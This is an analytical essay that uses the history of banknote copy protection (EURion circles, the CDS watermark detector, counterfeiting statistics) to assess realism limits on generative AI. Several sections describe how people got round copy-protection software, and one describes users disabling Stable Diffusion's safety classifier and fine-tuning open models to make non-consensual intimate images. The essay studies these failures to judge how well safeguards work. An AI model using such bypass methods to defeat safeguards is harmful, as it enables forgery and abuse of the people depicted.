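# What banknote copy protection teaches about limiting the realism of generative AI

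## Why put a limit inside a tool that copies or creates images?

Many colour copiers, printers and image-editing programs contain a hidden check that makes them refuse to reproduce a banknote. The check detects features that central banks print into their notes, such as the EURion constellation, a pattern of small circles, or the digital watermark behind the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS). Manufacturers began building in these checks in the 1990s, when ordinary office equipment had become good enough to print counterfeits that shopkeepers would accept. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), a study by an American scientific advisory body, uses the word "blocks" for technology that stops a fake from being made. From here on, "block" means any check that makes a tool refuse an item it recognises.

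Since 2022, anyone with a computer has been able to make convincing photographs of things that never happened. Some AI developers have responded by restricting their generators to cartoons, sketches or robotic speech, so that nothing they produce could pass for a real photograph or a human voice. This is a realism limit, and stylization is the kind that allows only visibly artificial styles.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett linked banknotes and AI in a 2023 essay against "counterfeit people", meaning AI systems that pass as human. He calls the success against counterfeit money "limited but impressive", since fakes are only a nuisance to most people and hardly anyone inspects every $20 bill. *The problem with counterfeit people* (Wadler, 2023) reproduces the passage.

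### How counterfeiting left the print shop

For most of the twentieth century, a counterfeiter needed an offset press, special supplies and the skill to use them. That investment paid off only over a long print run. The National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) explains that professionals bought so much equipment, involved so many people and printed so many notes that the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, could normally find them.

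Colour copiers let people counterfeit banknotes without skill, but at first few people had access to one. In 1985 only two companies sold them, for more than $40,000 each. By 1993 one model cost $13,500, and the Council's committee expected colour ink-jet printers to cost $1,000 or less by 1995. The value of fakes from office copiers was still small, but it had risen from $1 million in 1990 to between $6 million and $8 million in 1992. Ink-jet fakes had only just appeared. Over nine months the Secret Service logged 205 separate cases with a combined face value of about $66,000, and in many of them the culprit passed only one or two notes.

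Digital counterfeiters capture an image, clean it up and print it, and all three steps became cheap. The National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) reports that a professional image-processing system cost about $1 million in 1981, and by 2006 a better one cost less than $2,000, including the computer. A printer cost less than $100 and produced better quality than anyone had foreseen in the early days of ink-jet.

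At the U.S. House of Representatives' hearing *Counterfeiting Using Personal Computers* (1998), Secret Service specialist Lorelei Pagano displayed a banknote on a laptop screen, changed its serial numbers and sent it to the printer. The laptop had cost about $3,500, the scanner $129 and the printer $350. She hadn't needed the scanner that day because she had downloaded the images from the internet. The chairman, Michael Castle, said he probably wouldn't have looked twice at the fake if somebody had handed it to him.

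The new counterfeiters were often young and unskilled at crime. *Making Money Keeps Getting Easier*, a 2000 article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, describes three friends who queued at a McDonald's and each paid with a homemade $20 bill. The cashier accepted all three, and the bills drew suspicion only because they ended up in the same drawer on the same day. Juveniles were involved in 17 percent of the cases with printer-made notes. Small operations were also harder to intercept. In 1995 the Secret Service seized 70 percent of domestic fakes before they reached the public, but by 2000 it was seizing 26 percent.

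The most quoted measure of the change comes from a 2003 Treasury report to Congress. In fiscal 1995 the Secret Service shut down 29 digital operations, or 18.9 percent of all the counterfeiting operations it suppressed in the United States. In fiscal 2001 it shut down 608, or 93.4 percent. These figures count operations, so a student with a printer counts the same as a plant with a press. Counting notes gives a lower share. According to the *Deterrence Fact Sheet* of the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing, digital methods accounted for less than 1 percent of the counterfeit notes detected in the country in 1995 and nearly 40 percent in 2002. Both measures rose, but the 93.4 percent figure describes who was counterfeiting far better than how much fake money they made.

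### Five classes of counterfeiter

The Research Council's 2007 study sorts counterfeiters into five classes by their tools and by how they get people to accept fakes as genuine.

| Class | Tools | How the notes reach the public |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Handwork on a genuine note, such as pasting on higher numbers | Singly, through the counterfeiter |
| Opportunist | Home or office equipment bought for legitimate purposes | Singly, through the counterfeiter or friends |
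| Petty criminal | The same equipment, plus better paper, inks and techniques | Singly, through the counterfeiter or criminal associates |
| Professional criminal | Offset presses, high-end ink-jet printers, specialty materials | In bulk, through criminal networks |
| State-sponsored | The government's own printing methods, with specially made paper | Through legitimate and illegitimate networks, often via unwitting people |

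Copiers and printers created a class of opportunist counterfeiters. The National Research Council puts their median age at perhaps 18. They print a few notes when they want them, usually twenties, and spend them in shops. Petty criminals own much the same machines but intend to keep counterfeiting, and they trade tricks online, including ways to get around the pen that cashiers use to test for starch in the paper. Professionals and states are at the other end of the range. State-sponsored "supernotes" come off an intaglio press, which forces ink into the paper and gives real bills their raised feel.

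In fiscal 2005, people in the United States accepted about $56.2 million in fake notes, according to Secret Service figures in the same study. More than half of that, about $31.3 million, was in notes made on ink-jet printers and copiers, which the study attributes to opportunists and petty criminals. State-sponsored presses accounted for only $1.4 million.

The 1993 committee named casual counterfeiters as the greatest threat to the currency because they would be numerous, scattered and almost impossible to track. It imagined an office worker who suddenly needs a few hundred dollars, stays after hours to use the colour copier, and tries the result in a change machine. The committee judged that people who were not otherwise criminals would do this if they had the opportunity, urgently needed cash, expected not to get caught and thought the crime was harmless.

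A block reduces the opportunity for misuse, but only among people who use the tool that contains it. A check inside a photocopier does not stop someone who owns an offset press. Its effect on people who do use the photocopier depends on how much they want the money. The National Research Council wrote in its 2006 report that simple copy protection might deter an opportunist, but that the spread of "hacks" online meant it would not deter a criminal with intent. The case for blocks therefore rests on friction, meaning that they make misuse slower, harder, more expensive or riskier without making it impossible.

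### The image generators of 2022

Faked photographs of real people are much older than AI, but making them took practice with an editing program such as Photoshop. Early AI generators made images that viewers could often tell from real photographs. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) places the turning point in 2022, when two products let anyone who could type a description make photorealistic images.

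Both were generative models, programs that learn patterns from a large body of existing material and produce new material with the same patterns. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts little by little. When a user types a request, the program uses those numbers to calculate an image. None of the numbers is labeled "faces" or "photographs", which is one reason it is hard to remove a single ability from a finished model.

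Training an image model takes far more computing than running it. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the company trained Stable Diffusion on a cluster of 4,000 specialised chips over about a month. The finished model ran on a consumer graphics card with less than 10 gigabytes of memory and made a picture in a few seconds.

OpenAI had released the other product, DALL-E 2, in April 2022. It kept the weights on its own servers, so it could check both the users' requests and the pictures it sent back. OpenAI reported blocking explicit prompts and celebrities' names, screening the finished images and suspending suspicious accounts. It had also removed sexual material from the training data. Researchers later got some explicit images out of the system, though Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make sexual images of particular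 people.

Stable Diffusion followed in August. The difference, Willison (2022) wrote that week in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, was that "they released the whole thing". Anyone could download the weights. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* mentions a safety classifier, on by default, that removes unwanted images, and a licence that makes users responsible for lawful use. The classifier was separate software that ran alongside the model on the user's own machine, and Kamachee and colleagues describe disabling it as trivial.

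An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and change. It is not necessarily open source, because the developer may keep the training data and code private. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a range of arrangements, from models that no outsider can use, through apps and paid online access, to full publication of weights, data and code. The important step for safeguards is the release of the weights, because a company can correct a fault for every user at once while the model runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights or make anyone install an update. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies remain elsewhere.

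People who download a model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples to add or restore an ability. In September 2022, a month after Stable Diffusion came out, DreamBooth let users teach a model one person's appearance from three to five photographs. Before that, Kamachee and colleagues write, people who misused Stable Diffusion had mostly targeted celebrities. Now a few pictures from anyone's social media page were enough. Dozens of "nudifier" apps soon let non-technical users produce, in minutes, non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual images of a real person made or shared without consent. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, a total that covers other kinds of child exploitation as well as generated images.

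For the second time, work that had required a skilled trade became possible at home, and this time the change was faster. The price of colour copying equipment fell from $40,000 to that of a home printer in about a decade. Photorealistic image generation went from a supervised service to a free download in four months.

### Four things a maker can build in

To prevent misuse, the maker of a copier or image generator can have the tool refuse certain items, lower the realism of all its output, mark that output, or the maker can limit who has access to the tool. Products often combine these methods, as DALL-E 2 did, but the methods fail in different ways.

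A tool can refuse to copy or create something only if it can recognize it. The Boston Fed describes office copiers with a chip that identifies currency. When the chip detects money, the copier prints a black sheet and stops working until a technician resets it. People who never copy money don't notice the chip. But the maker has to know in advance what the tool should refuse, and the detector can still block something innocent (a false positive) or miss something it should block (a false negative).

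Stylization and other realism limits need no detector, because they apply to every output. They therefore can't fail through misrecognition, but they also restrict every honest user, including someone who wants a realistic picture of a kitchen. The best-known example for pictures is Apple's Image Playground, which launched with cartoon and illustration styles but no photographic one. For speech, Schneier and Raghavan propose in *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* that every talking AI should run its voice through a ring modulator, the device once used to give actors playing robots a metallic sound. They want a cue that works in any language and within a second. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AI voices should sound robotic again* (2025), they expect most uses of AI speech to run through the popular voice services of large companies. Their plan is therefore aimed at the mainstream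 market and leaves open what happens outside it.

The 1993 banknote committee wanted something between these two that would degrade only copies of banknotes. It recommended features, in the note or in the machine, that would make casual counterfeiters' copies "obviously different" from real currency and impossible to pass without a good deal of extra work.

Marking leaves the fake intact and helps someone identify it later. By 1998 some manufacturers were voluntarily adding a code of tiny dots to colour copies, from which the Secret Service could trace the machine. Castle asked at the U.S. House of Representatives hearing whether an expert could alter the code. Dennis Lynch, who ran the Secret Service's counterfeit division, said it was possible: "Whatever is engineered can be reverse engineered." The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two kinds of marking available to AI developers.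 Watermarks are faint patterns in the pixels or the sound wave, and metadata is information stored in the file about its origin. Users can tamper with both. Dennett also proposed a form of marking. He cited the EURion constellation, which makes copiers refuse to copy banknotes, but he wanted AI to disclose that it is AI.

Withholding a tool means that the public never gets it, or gets it only on the maker's terms. In 1985, teenagers didn't have colour copiers because they couldn't afford them, not because anyone had decided to withhold them, and that protection ended when the price fell.

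Building machines that refuse to copy banknotes has the longest record of use against forgery by ordinary people with ordinary equipment, at about three decades. Limits on realism in generative AI have been used for only a few years. Some of the experience with banknotes ought to apply to them, because both measures target people with household tools and limited patience, and both work by making misuse inconvenient. Two differences could undermine the comparison. A central bank designs its notes and can add whatever signal a detector needs, whereas a realism limit has to cover faces, voices and scenes that nobody designed. Copier makers also sold closed machines with the check inside, while Stability AI released a model file that users could modify.

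## How do copiers and image editors recognise a banknote, and how were they got round?

The first copiers that refused banknotes worked from stored pictures of particular notes. The National Research Council's 1993 committee described one maker's system, which scanned each original four times. The first scan found roughly where a note might be, and the second found its exact position and angle. On the third, the copier calculated where the note's printed seal should be and checked that spot. If the seal was there, the fourth scan produced a solid black copy. The machine could reportedly store 32 images, four from each of eight currencies.

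*Image processing method and device and scanner and printer equipped with same* (Sonoda, Akagi and colleagues, 1997), a patent application for the Japanese electronics company Omron, lists several faults in this approach. The stored data took up so much memory that a copier could recognise only a few kinds of money. A folded corner could spoil the calculation of where the seal should be. Repeated scanning slowed the machine down, and a copier could not recognise notes issued after it was built. Omron proposed printing one small pattern on every protected document and having the copier search only for that. The 1993 committee had recommended much the same thing, a single feature that machines could easily detect and that many countries would put on their notes.

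### Five small circles

Central banks were already working with Omron. In July 1995 the chairman of a central-bank study group's steering committee wrote to Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, to report progress. Armand (1995) described a "common mark" that Omron had developed for the association of Japanese copier manufacturers, whose members then made all the world's colour copiers. The group expected new copiers to recognise the mark from August 1996. The drawbacks it saw were that countries would have to redesign their notes and that people might get round the system once they knew what the mark was for.

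The group therefore wanted every copier to have a second, unrelated detector that would respond to special fibres in the banknote paper. A counterfeiter would find trial and error much harder with two different technologies to beat. The manufacturers were unenthusiastic, and minutes that the Bank for International Settlements (1998) circulated three years later show the suppliers still trying to convince them.

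Omron's method detects small yellow marks by their colour. A scanner measures red, green and blue light at each point on the page. Yellow ink absorbs blue light, so a mark that people hardly notice shows up as a dark spot in the blue measurement. The detector keeps the points where blue is low enough and discards any whose red and green values don't fit yellow. That leaves a black-and-white map of the yellow marks.

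The detector then compares each speck with a stored shape and records the positions of those that match. A note can lie at any angle on the glass, so the detector works out the angle from one group of marks and checks whether the other marks are where they should be. It then scores how well the marks fit the pattern, and if the score is high, the copier stops or prints a black page. This takes only one scan and doesn't require a separate picture of each country's money.

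The central banks did not tell the public what the mark looked like. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, found it in early 2002 while experimenting with a Xerox copier that refused to copy banknotes, according to the encyclopaedia article *EURion constellation*. *The EURion Constellation* (Kuhn, 2002), a single page dated 8 February, describes five circles, each 1 mm across, usually yellow but often green or orange. The name combines the constellation Orion with EUR, the currency code for the euro. On the $20 bill issued soon afterwards, the circles are the zeros of tiny yellow 20s scattered over the background.

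Kuhn's circles are almost certainly Omron's common mark. Both are described as small yellow marks that a machine finds in the blue measurement, although the example in the patent application arranges its marks along the outlines of squares. Officials have never confirmed the match. *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS*, a Federal Reserve draft of answers for journalists, includes a refusal to comment in case they ask about the yellow numbers.

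Experimenters found that five of the circles on an otherwise blank sheet were enough to make their copier treat it as currency, according to a 2004 mailing-list post, *Security clampdown on the home PC banknote forgers*. This was one model of copier, but the result illustrates the weakness that Armand's group had worried about. Anyone who knows about the circles knows exactly what a counterfeiter must hide, and can also use them to stop a copier from reproducing something that isn't money.

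### A watermark in the artwork

A person can copy a banknote with a scanner and a home printer instead of a copier. Armand's group already considered scanners attached to personal computers a potentially greater threat than copiers, and by June 1998 it had commissioned Digimarc, a company that hides digital information in images. Digimarc told the central banks that software could look for a hidden mark when somebody scans a note, opens the image file or prints it. According to minutes from the Bank for International Settlements, the banks received the idea warmly but were less sure how well the software would withstand hacking and how quickly manufacturers would adopt it.

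*Methods for identifying equipment used in counterfeiting* (Rhoads, 2004), one of Digimarc's patents, outlines how this digital watermark works. The designer slightly changes the fine lines of the note's artwork so that together they carry several bits of data, which software can read from a scan. The technique is unrelated to the traditional watermark that appears when someone holds a note up to the light. Digimarc thought false positives would be very rare, because a particular string of data spread across an engraving is far less likely to occur by chance than five circles, which might turn up in a wallpaper pattern or a star chart.

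The public learned about the finished system, the CDS, in January 2004, when customers found that Photoshop CS, the latest version of Adobe's image editor, would not open a picture of the new $20 bill. According to Mitchell's *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*, a program with the CDS stops what it is doing, shows a message that it does not support unauthorised processing of banknote designs, and directs the user to a website with the legal rules.

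The central banks' consortium, the CBCDG, gave Adobe the detector, called the CDS, free of charge as a compiled library, so Adobe could run the code but not read its source. *Currency Detector Easy to Defeat* (Ulbrich, Wired, 2004) quotes Adobe's Kevin Connor as saying the company checked that the code was stable, didn't slow customers down and didn't mistake ordinary photos for banknotes.

Other manufacturers had the same sealed code. *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security* (Murdoch and Laurie, 2004) lists Jasc's image editor Paint Shop Pro, Hewlett-Packard's printer drivers and Canon's scanner software. The Federal Reserve cited confidentiality agreements and would not say how many companies had adopted the code (Route Fifty, *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters*, 2004). Microsoft said that Windows did not contain it. Its statement appears in a news story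 that officials circulated, included in *Adobe & the BEP* (Cameron, 2004). In the same story, the security researcher Gene Spafford asked what else the software was doing, since it wasn't Adobe's.

The detector could recognise only notes whose artwork contained the watermark. The E-Sylum's *Anti-Counterfeiting Software* (2004) reports the results of a columnist who tried a range of currencies in Photoshop CS. The program detected the new US $20, the 10 and 20 euro notes, three Canadian denominations and the English £20, but not the US $1, $10, $50 and $100 or the old $20. A block that depends on a mark in the note therefore covers almost no notes at first, and covers more only as central banks replace their designs and withdraw the old ones.

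### Murdoch's experiments

The algorithm was secret, but anyone with Photoshop could test whether it would open a particular image. Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at Cambridge, automated this by generating altered images of banknotes, feeding them to the software and recording the results. In *Software Detection of Currency* (Murdoch, 2004), he began with the obvious guess that image editors searched for the same circles as copiers.

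| Test image | Circles present? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a £10 note with every known set of circles | Yes | Opened |
| The same part, one column of pixels wider | Yes | Blocked |
| The wider part with the circles blanked out | No | Blocked |
| Part of the new $20 bill with a black border | No | Blocked |
| The same image without the border | No | Opened |
| A tiled version of the bordered image, with the same mix of colours | No | Opened |

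The circles were neither necessary nor sufficient for detection, and Murdoch concluded that the software probably ignored them. The last comparison in the table also showed that the software was not simply counting the colours in the picture. Photoshop and Paint Shop Pro made the same mistakes on borderline images, which suggested that they shared one detector. He found the letters DMRC, Digimarc's stock-market symbol, in the code.

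Murdoch next tested how much of a note the detector needed. He picked starting points 500 pixels apart on a 3,524 by 1,906 pixel scan of a £20 note and, at each one, searched for the smallest square that the software still recognised. The smallest were about 320 by 320 pixels, or roughly 1.5 percent of the note's area. His crops suggest that some parts of a note trigger the detector much more strongly than others. The strongest areas tended to have very fine line patterns that already serve to spoil copies. This variation would explain why a photographer on a web forum could open some pictures of parts of notes without trouble, which had led the photographer to decide that the check worked only on whole notes.

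Response times gave another clue. The software quickly opened ordinary pictures and quickly rejected unaltered banknotes, but it took a few seconds longer on borderline images, whether it opened or rejected them. Murdoch suggested that the detector runs a series of tests, starting with the quick ones and saving the slower, more accurate ones for difficult cases. Each test would update a running score. The program would block the image if the score reached an upper limit, open it if the score fell to a lower limit, and otherwise run another test. This design would explain how Adobe could check images without annoying its customers, since almost every picture would need only the first test. It is still an inference from response times, however.

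By December 2004 Murdoch and the programmer Ben Laurie had taken the compiled code apart and watched it run. They described a detector that divides an image into segments, sharpens them and converts them into frequencies, so that a fine repeating pattern stands out even where the eye sees only grey. It compares each value with the average of its neighbours, which makes faint peaks easier to find. It also uses log-polar coordinates, in which turning or enlarging an image shifts the pattern sideways or up and down, so the software can find the pattern without first knowing the note's size or angle.

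Murdoch could not produce a false positive, but small changes to borderline images made the software miss them. He judged that its designers had deliberately favoured false negatives. His failure to find a false positive fits what the manufacturers had asked for, but it does not establish how often false positives occur, because he published only a few preliminary results and most of his test images started out as banknotes.

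### Why the detector lets some notes through

Any detector of this kind gives each image a score and blocks those that score above a threshold. With a higher threshold, it wrongly blocks fewer images of other things but misses more banknotes. The best threshold depends on how common each kind of image is and on who is harmed by each kind of mistake.

Banknotes are a tiny share of what people open in an image editor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that customers open 200 million images a day and 20 of them are attempts at counterfeiting. Even a detector that wrongly blocked only one in 100,000 innocent images would block about 2,000 of them a day. If it also caught all 20 counterfeiting attempts, 99 percent of the images it blocked would still be innocent.

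The two errors also harm different people. A false positive annoys a paying customer, who may switch to a competitor's product, while a false negative eventually costs $20 to a shopkeeper who can't know which program the counterfeiter used. The National Research Council's committee anticipated this in 1993. It reasoned that nobody would buy an expensive copier that refused to copy documents resembling money, and that "market forces will eliminate any feature that diminishes the usefulness of the copier."

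Adobe's behaviour fits that prediction well. Adobe rejected earlier versions of the detector because they produced too many false positives, according to a company statement that Murdoch cites. Connor told Ulbrich that the earlier technology had also caused performance problems. He admitted that people could get round the version Adobe accepted and probably always would, but said that making it "ironclad" would disrupt customers' work. An internal Bank of Canada memo, *Media Enquiry regarding CDS* (2004), records that manufacturers took part voluntarily and were very concerned about performance and user experience. Fewer programs might therefore have included a stricter detector, even if it had caught more notes.

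A central bank can design a mark that other pictures almost never contain, so a detector's scores for banknotes and for other pictures overlap less. This reduces the trade-off between missing banknotes and blocking innocent pictures. A detector for pictures that nobody marked in advance has to accept more misses or more false alarms.

Even a perfect banknote detector would stop some lawful work, because it cannot detect what the user intends. US law at the time allowed colour reproductions of banknotes if they were one-sided and smaller than 75 percent or larger than 150 percent of actual size, provided that people destroyed the files afterwards. Photoshop also blocked designers making these lawful reproductions. Adobe told them to get approved images from their central bank. Ulbrich found that the images on the US Bureau of Engraving and Printing's website were low-resolution and had "SPECIMEN"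 across them in red, and that better ones required a written request, which usually took two weeks. In a public statement preserved in the forum thread *Photoshop CS Adds Banknote Image Detection, Blocking?* (Nagash, 2004), Adobe acknowledged the inconvenience and said it hoped this would not be a huge burden on the small group of customers who needed to reproduce such images.

The 1993 committee had other worries about the first copier system. It didn't know how the copier would handle a note that was already an imperfect fake, or whether the check would still work when a computer sent the image straight to the printing mechanism. Legal restrictions had prevented the members from testing the system themselves. They congratulated the manufacturer and expected the feature to deter casual counterfeiters for a while, but they didn't expect it to last against people with technical knowledge,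 who could learn the detector's rules and look for ways to avoid them.

### Five ways round the check

Photoshop users began finding ways past the check almost as soon as they heard about it. The methods fall into five broad classes, which require very different amounts of skill.

A counterfeiter can alter an image so that the detector misses it, and *Software detection of banknote images* (Murdoch, 2006) reports that some minor manipulations were enough. A patient person can keep trying, because the software runs on their own computer, answers within seconds, and shows only a message box when it detects a banknote. Repeated attempts are much harder on a copier that locks itself until a technician arrives. The final picture must still look like money, which limits how much the alterations can damage it.

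Patching the software takes more skill, but once one person has done it, others can use the patch. Murdoch thought the detector's code would be hard to read but comparatively easy to bypass. An image editor has to call the detector and act on the result, and someone can patch out this step without understanding how the detector recognises a banknote. The manufacturer of the 1993 copier had tried to prevent this kind of bypass by designing the electronics so that the machine would not work with the detector disabled. This is harder to do in software on a computer that the user controls.

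People could avoid the check without any skill by using an older version of the software. On the day Adobe published its statement, a member of the same forum suggested, "So, use photoshop 7". Adobe could add the check to new copies of Photoshop, but it couldn't remove old copies from people's computers. Some users also found ways to bring banknote images into the new version without triggering the check. Adobe explained that Photoshop didn't run the detector during most operations. This kept the program fast but left gaps. Manufacturers can close such gaps with updates, and old equipment eventually wears out, so these workarounds should become less common over time.

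Free software poses a more lasting problem. Many free programs come under the GPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a program to share its source code, but the central banks supplied the CDS only in sealed form. Murdoch and Laurie pointed out that publishing the detector's source would not solve this, because a counterfeiter could delete the check and rebuild the program. They thought this might not matter if the aim was only to stop casual counterfeiting. They also wondered how far a legal requirement would extend, since general-purpose programming languages and operating systems can process images too.

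Finally, some counterfeiters use only tools that contain no check, such as an offset press. The National Academies note that enterprising counterfeiters can also build their own devices for capturing images, which lack the detectors that manufacturers install.

Of these methods, only altering the image becomes much easier for someone who knows how the detector works. Secrecy did not stop people from keeping an old program or choosing a free one. Checks at several stages were more useful, because the printer driver might still refuse a banknote that had been opened in an unchecked editor. To avoid the system altogether, a counterfeiter needed unchecked tools for scanning, editing and printing. The Federal Reserve's draft answers, *Basic statement about companies deploying CDS*, give the purpose of the CDS as raising "the cost, time, and visibility" of counterfeiting with a computer. That means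 making counterfeiting harder, which is compatible with all five classes.

### What is known today

The detector is still in use. Adobe's current help page, *Photoshop and CDS*, says the program prevents users from opening "detailed images of banknotes". CBCDG's *CDS*, the central banks' public account of the detector, describes it as one of several layers of protection and says it does not track what people do with their computers. The group also says independent testers have confirmed that it does not affect privacy. Digimarc's watermark is still central to the system, Mitchell writes, and the company's contract runs to the end of 2029.

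The outline of the method has therefore been public for two decades, but details that would help in judging its performance have not. Outsiders don't have the detection algorithm, the data that the watermark carries or a full list of the products that contain the check. They also don't know how much the code has changed since Murdoch and Laurie reverse-engineered it. The tests covered an early version in two programs, and the CBCDG's public account gives no figures for how often the current version misses a banknote or blocks a picture that doesn't show one.

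## Did the banknote checks reduce counterfeiting?

The checks probably put off some casual counterfeiters, but nobody has measured how many. Since the checks spread, fake notes have become rarer relative to genuine ones in the United States, the euro area and, until very recently, Canada. But over the same years central banks also redesigned their notes, cashiers learned what to look for, police closed large printing operations and shoppers paid in cash less often. The statistics count only fakes that somebody accepted or the police seized, so they don't measure how many the checks prevented.

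### The first full year after the CDS became public

In fiscal 2005 (October 2004 to September 2005), the first full American fiscal year after the public learned of the CDS, people in the United States accepted $56.2 million in counterfeit notes. Ink-jet notes made up $29.2 million of that, or 52 percent, and notes from foreign offset presses made up another $21.2 million, according to Secret Service figures in the National Research Council's 2007 study. The ink-jet notes were equal in value to nearly 1.5 million twenties.

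The digital share was also still growing. It was nearly 40 percent in 2002, and the National Research Council's 2006 report put it at 54 percent for 2005, counting both seized and passed notes.

A detector in the best-known image editor did not stop people from printing money at home. But fiscal 2005 was a poor test of what it could do, because many people still had older software and few American notes contained the watermark yet.

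### The National Research Council's verdict

The closest thing to an official judgement comes from the same 2007 study, in which the National Research Council wrote that blocks "undoubtedly deter casual counterfeiting" but could not keep out a determined hacker. It warned that even well-made blocks were "not a panacea" and that a badly made one could seriously interfere with the equipment.

The Council also rated security features against each of its five classes of counterfeiter. In 2006, it gave the CDS the top grade for deterrence against one class and the bottom grade against another. These two classes are almost certainly hobbyists (the Council's term at the time for opportunists) and petty criminals, who both rely on home and office equipment. In 2007, the Council used a simpler scale and credited the digital watermark with some value against only one class, which best fits opportunists.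 The traditional watermark, which people see by holding a note to the light, had earned a grade against all five classes in 2006.

These ratings are expert opinion. The Council called its 2006 table "highly qualitative" and based it on reasoning about which tools each class uses. Neither study compared counterfeiting with and without a check. The Council's model of how fakes reach the public includes a production rate, which a block should lower, but the Council had no measurement of how much.

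"Undoubtedly" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports, though the reasoning is sensible. A teenager who tries to copy a twenty on an office copier and gets a black page has to find another method, and some won't bother. But more than a decade after the first copier checks, the conclusions in the National Academies Press edition of the study still describe casual counterfeiters as "a particularly onerous threat".

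### The American record since 2000

The best recent estimate comes from Ruth Judson, an economist at the Federal Reserve. Her paper *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (2025) finds that there is most likely about one fake for every 80,000 notes circulating in the United States, with an upper bound of about one in 40,000.

Judson estimated the value of counterfeit notes in circulation from two sets of records. Federal Reserve offices inspect the notes that banks send them and count the suspected fakes. Multiplying the share of suspected fakes by the number of notes in circulation gives a minimum, because shops and banks catch most fakes before they reach the Federal Reserve. The Secret Service receives about 30 times as many fakes, worth $102 million in fiscal 2023, but that total covers a whole year. Investigators find that a typical fake survives for about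 a month, so only around a twelfth of the total would be circulating at any one time. Judson's likely figure is $15 million, and her maximum is $30 million.

The previous government estimate, based on data from 2005, was one in 10,000. Compared with that, the new estimate suggests an eightfold improvement, but some of the difference comes from better information. Judson is now more confident that fakes don't last long, and if they are caught sooner, fewer are in circulation at any time for the same number caught. The yearly records are more reliable for judging the trend.

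| Fiscal year | Fakes accepted in the US, $ million | Suspected fakes per million $100 notes at the Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 39.7 | 41.3 |
| 2004 | 43.4 | 21.1 |
| 2008 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| 2012 | 80.6 | 12.3 |
| 2016 | 81.6 | 11.4 |
| 2020 | 99.6 | 8.4 |
| 2023 | 102.0 | 7.6 |

The value of accepted fakes rose about two and a half times, while the value of US currency in circulation more than quadrupled. Losses per dollar in circulation therefore fell by roughly 40 percent.

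The rate for $100 notes fell by more than 80 percent, but more than half of that drop had happened by fiscal 2004. The CDS can't have caused that early decline, since Photoshop would still open a picture of a $100 bill in early 2004. Judson points out that redesigned notes were replacing the old ones in those years. The Federal Reserve also sees mostly good fakes, because people tend to catch the crude ones earlier, so its count reflects the work of professionals more than the work of the casual counterfeiters the checks were meant to stop.

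Judson's breakdown by quality is the better evidence on home printing. She classes nearly 90 percent of fake notes of $20 and below as lower quality, which typically means they were made on ink-jet printers or copiers. These notes imitate few or none of the security features and pass only when the recipient hardly looks at them. All fakes of $20 and below totaled about $14 million in fiscal 2023, compared with $76 million in fake hundreds.

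Home equipment is still the usual way to fake low-value notes, but these fakes now cause a modest share of the losses. It is harder to tell whether home printing has declined since 2005, because the Secret Service's total for ink-jet and copier notes that year covered every denomination, and Judson doesn't give a dollar figure for crude fake $100 notes.

### What a rate per million leaves out

Europe's figures have also improved. Central banks withdrew 444,000 fake euro notes in 2025, a fifth fewer than the year before, according to the European Central Bank's press release *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). That was 14 for every million genuine notes, down from 18 in 2024, according to Banque de France's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes continues to be low in 2024* (2025). Most of the fakes were easy to spot, with very poor imitations of the security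 features or none at all.

A rate of this kind divides fakes by all genuine notes, including those people keep at home or abroad. Currency News' *PPM Gives False Sense of Security About Counterfeiting*, an article in a trade publication, argues that this is misleading because only about 20 percent of notes are in everyday use. Counterfeiters make fakes to spend, so the chance of being handed one is higher than the official rate implies. In 2023 the Bank of England had 4.6 billion notes in circulation and removed 116,000 fakes, a rate of 25 per million. If only a fifth of its notes were in everyday use, the rate among those would be about 125 per million.

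The objection is right about the risk to a shopkeeper. It also matters for the trend, because the share of notes that people hoard changes over time. Currency News reports that the share of Australian notes used for payments has fallen since the pandemic. When people hoard more genuine notes, the official rate falls even if shops receive just as many fakes. Hoarding could explain some of the American improvement, because Judson allows for dollars held abroad but not for those hoarded at home. It can't explain the latest European fall, because the number of fakes fell as well as the rate.

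Official counts also miss fakes that nobody reports. In the United States, a person who hands in a fake gets no compensation and may have to answer questions from the police. The National Research Council thought many people would rather destroy the note or keep it as a souvenir. The counts probably miss a larger share of the fakes made by teenagers with printers than of those made by gangs, whose notes the Secret Service sorts and traces.

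### Canada's rise and fall

Canada had a much worse problem than the United States. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) counted 648,330 fake notes passed or seized in 2004, up from 497,625 a year earlier. According to the RCMP's *Currency counterfeiting continues to rise* (2005), some Canadian shops were refusing large notes and some American shops were refusing Canadian money. The central bank's figure for 2004 was 470 fakes per million genuine notes, the highest on record, according to a local news report, *Education urged for B.C. businesses in battling bogus bills*.

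Canada's counterfeiting rate had fallen to 35 per million by 2010, according to the Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2020). The trade publication CCentral reports that the rate was nine per million in 2024, well below the central bank's ceiling of 30.

Counterfeiting in Canada began to fall just after the Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS) became public, when Photoshop already recognised three Canadian denominations. The timing alone is not enough to credit the software, because the Bank of Canada was also issuing notes with a holographic stripe, a watermark and a security thread, and teaching cashiers to check them. The National Research Council reported that this training had "dramatically decreased" the number of fakes that cash handlers accepted. Plastic notes are often credited with the fall, but most of it happened before they were issued.

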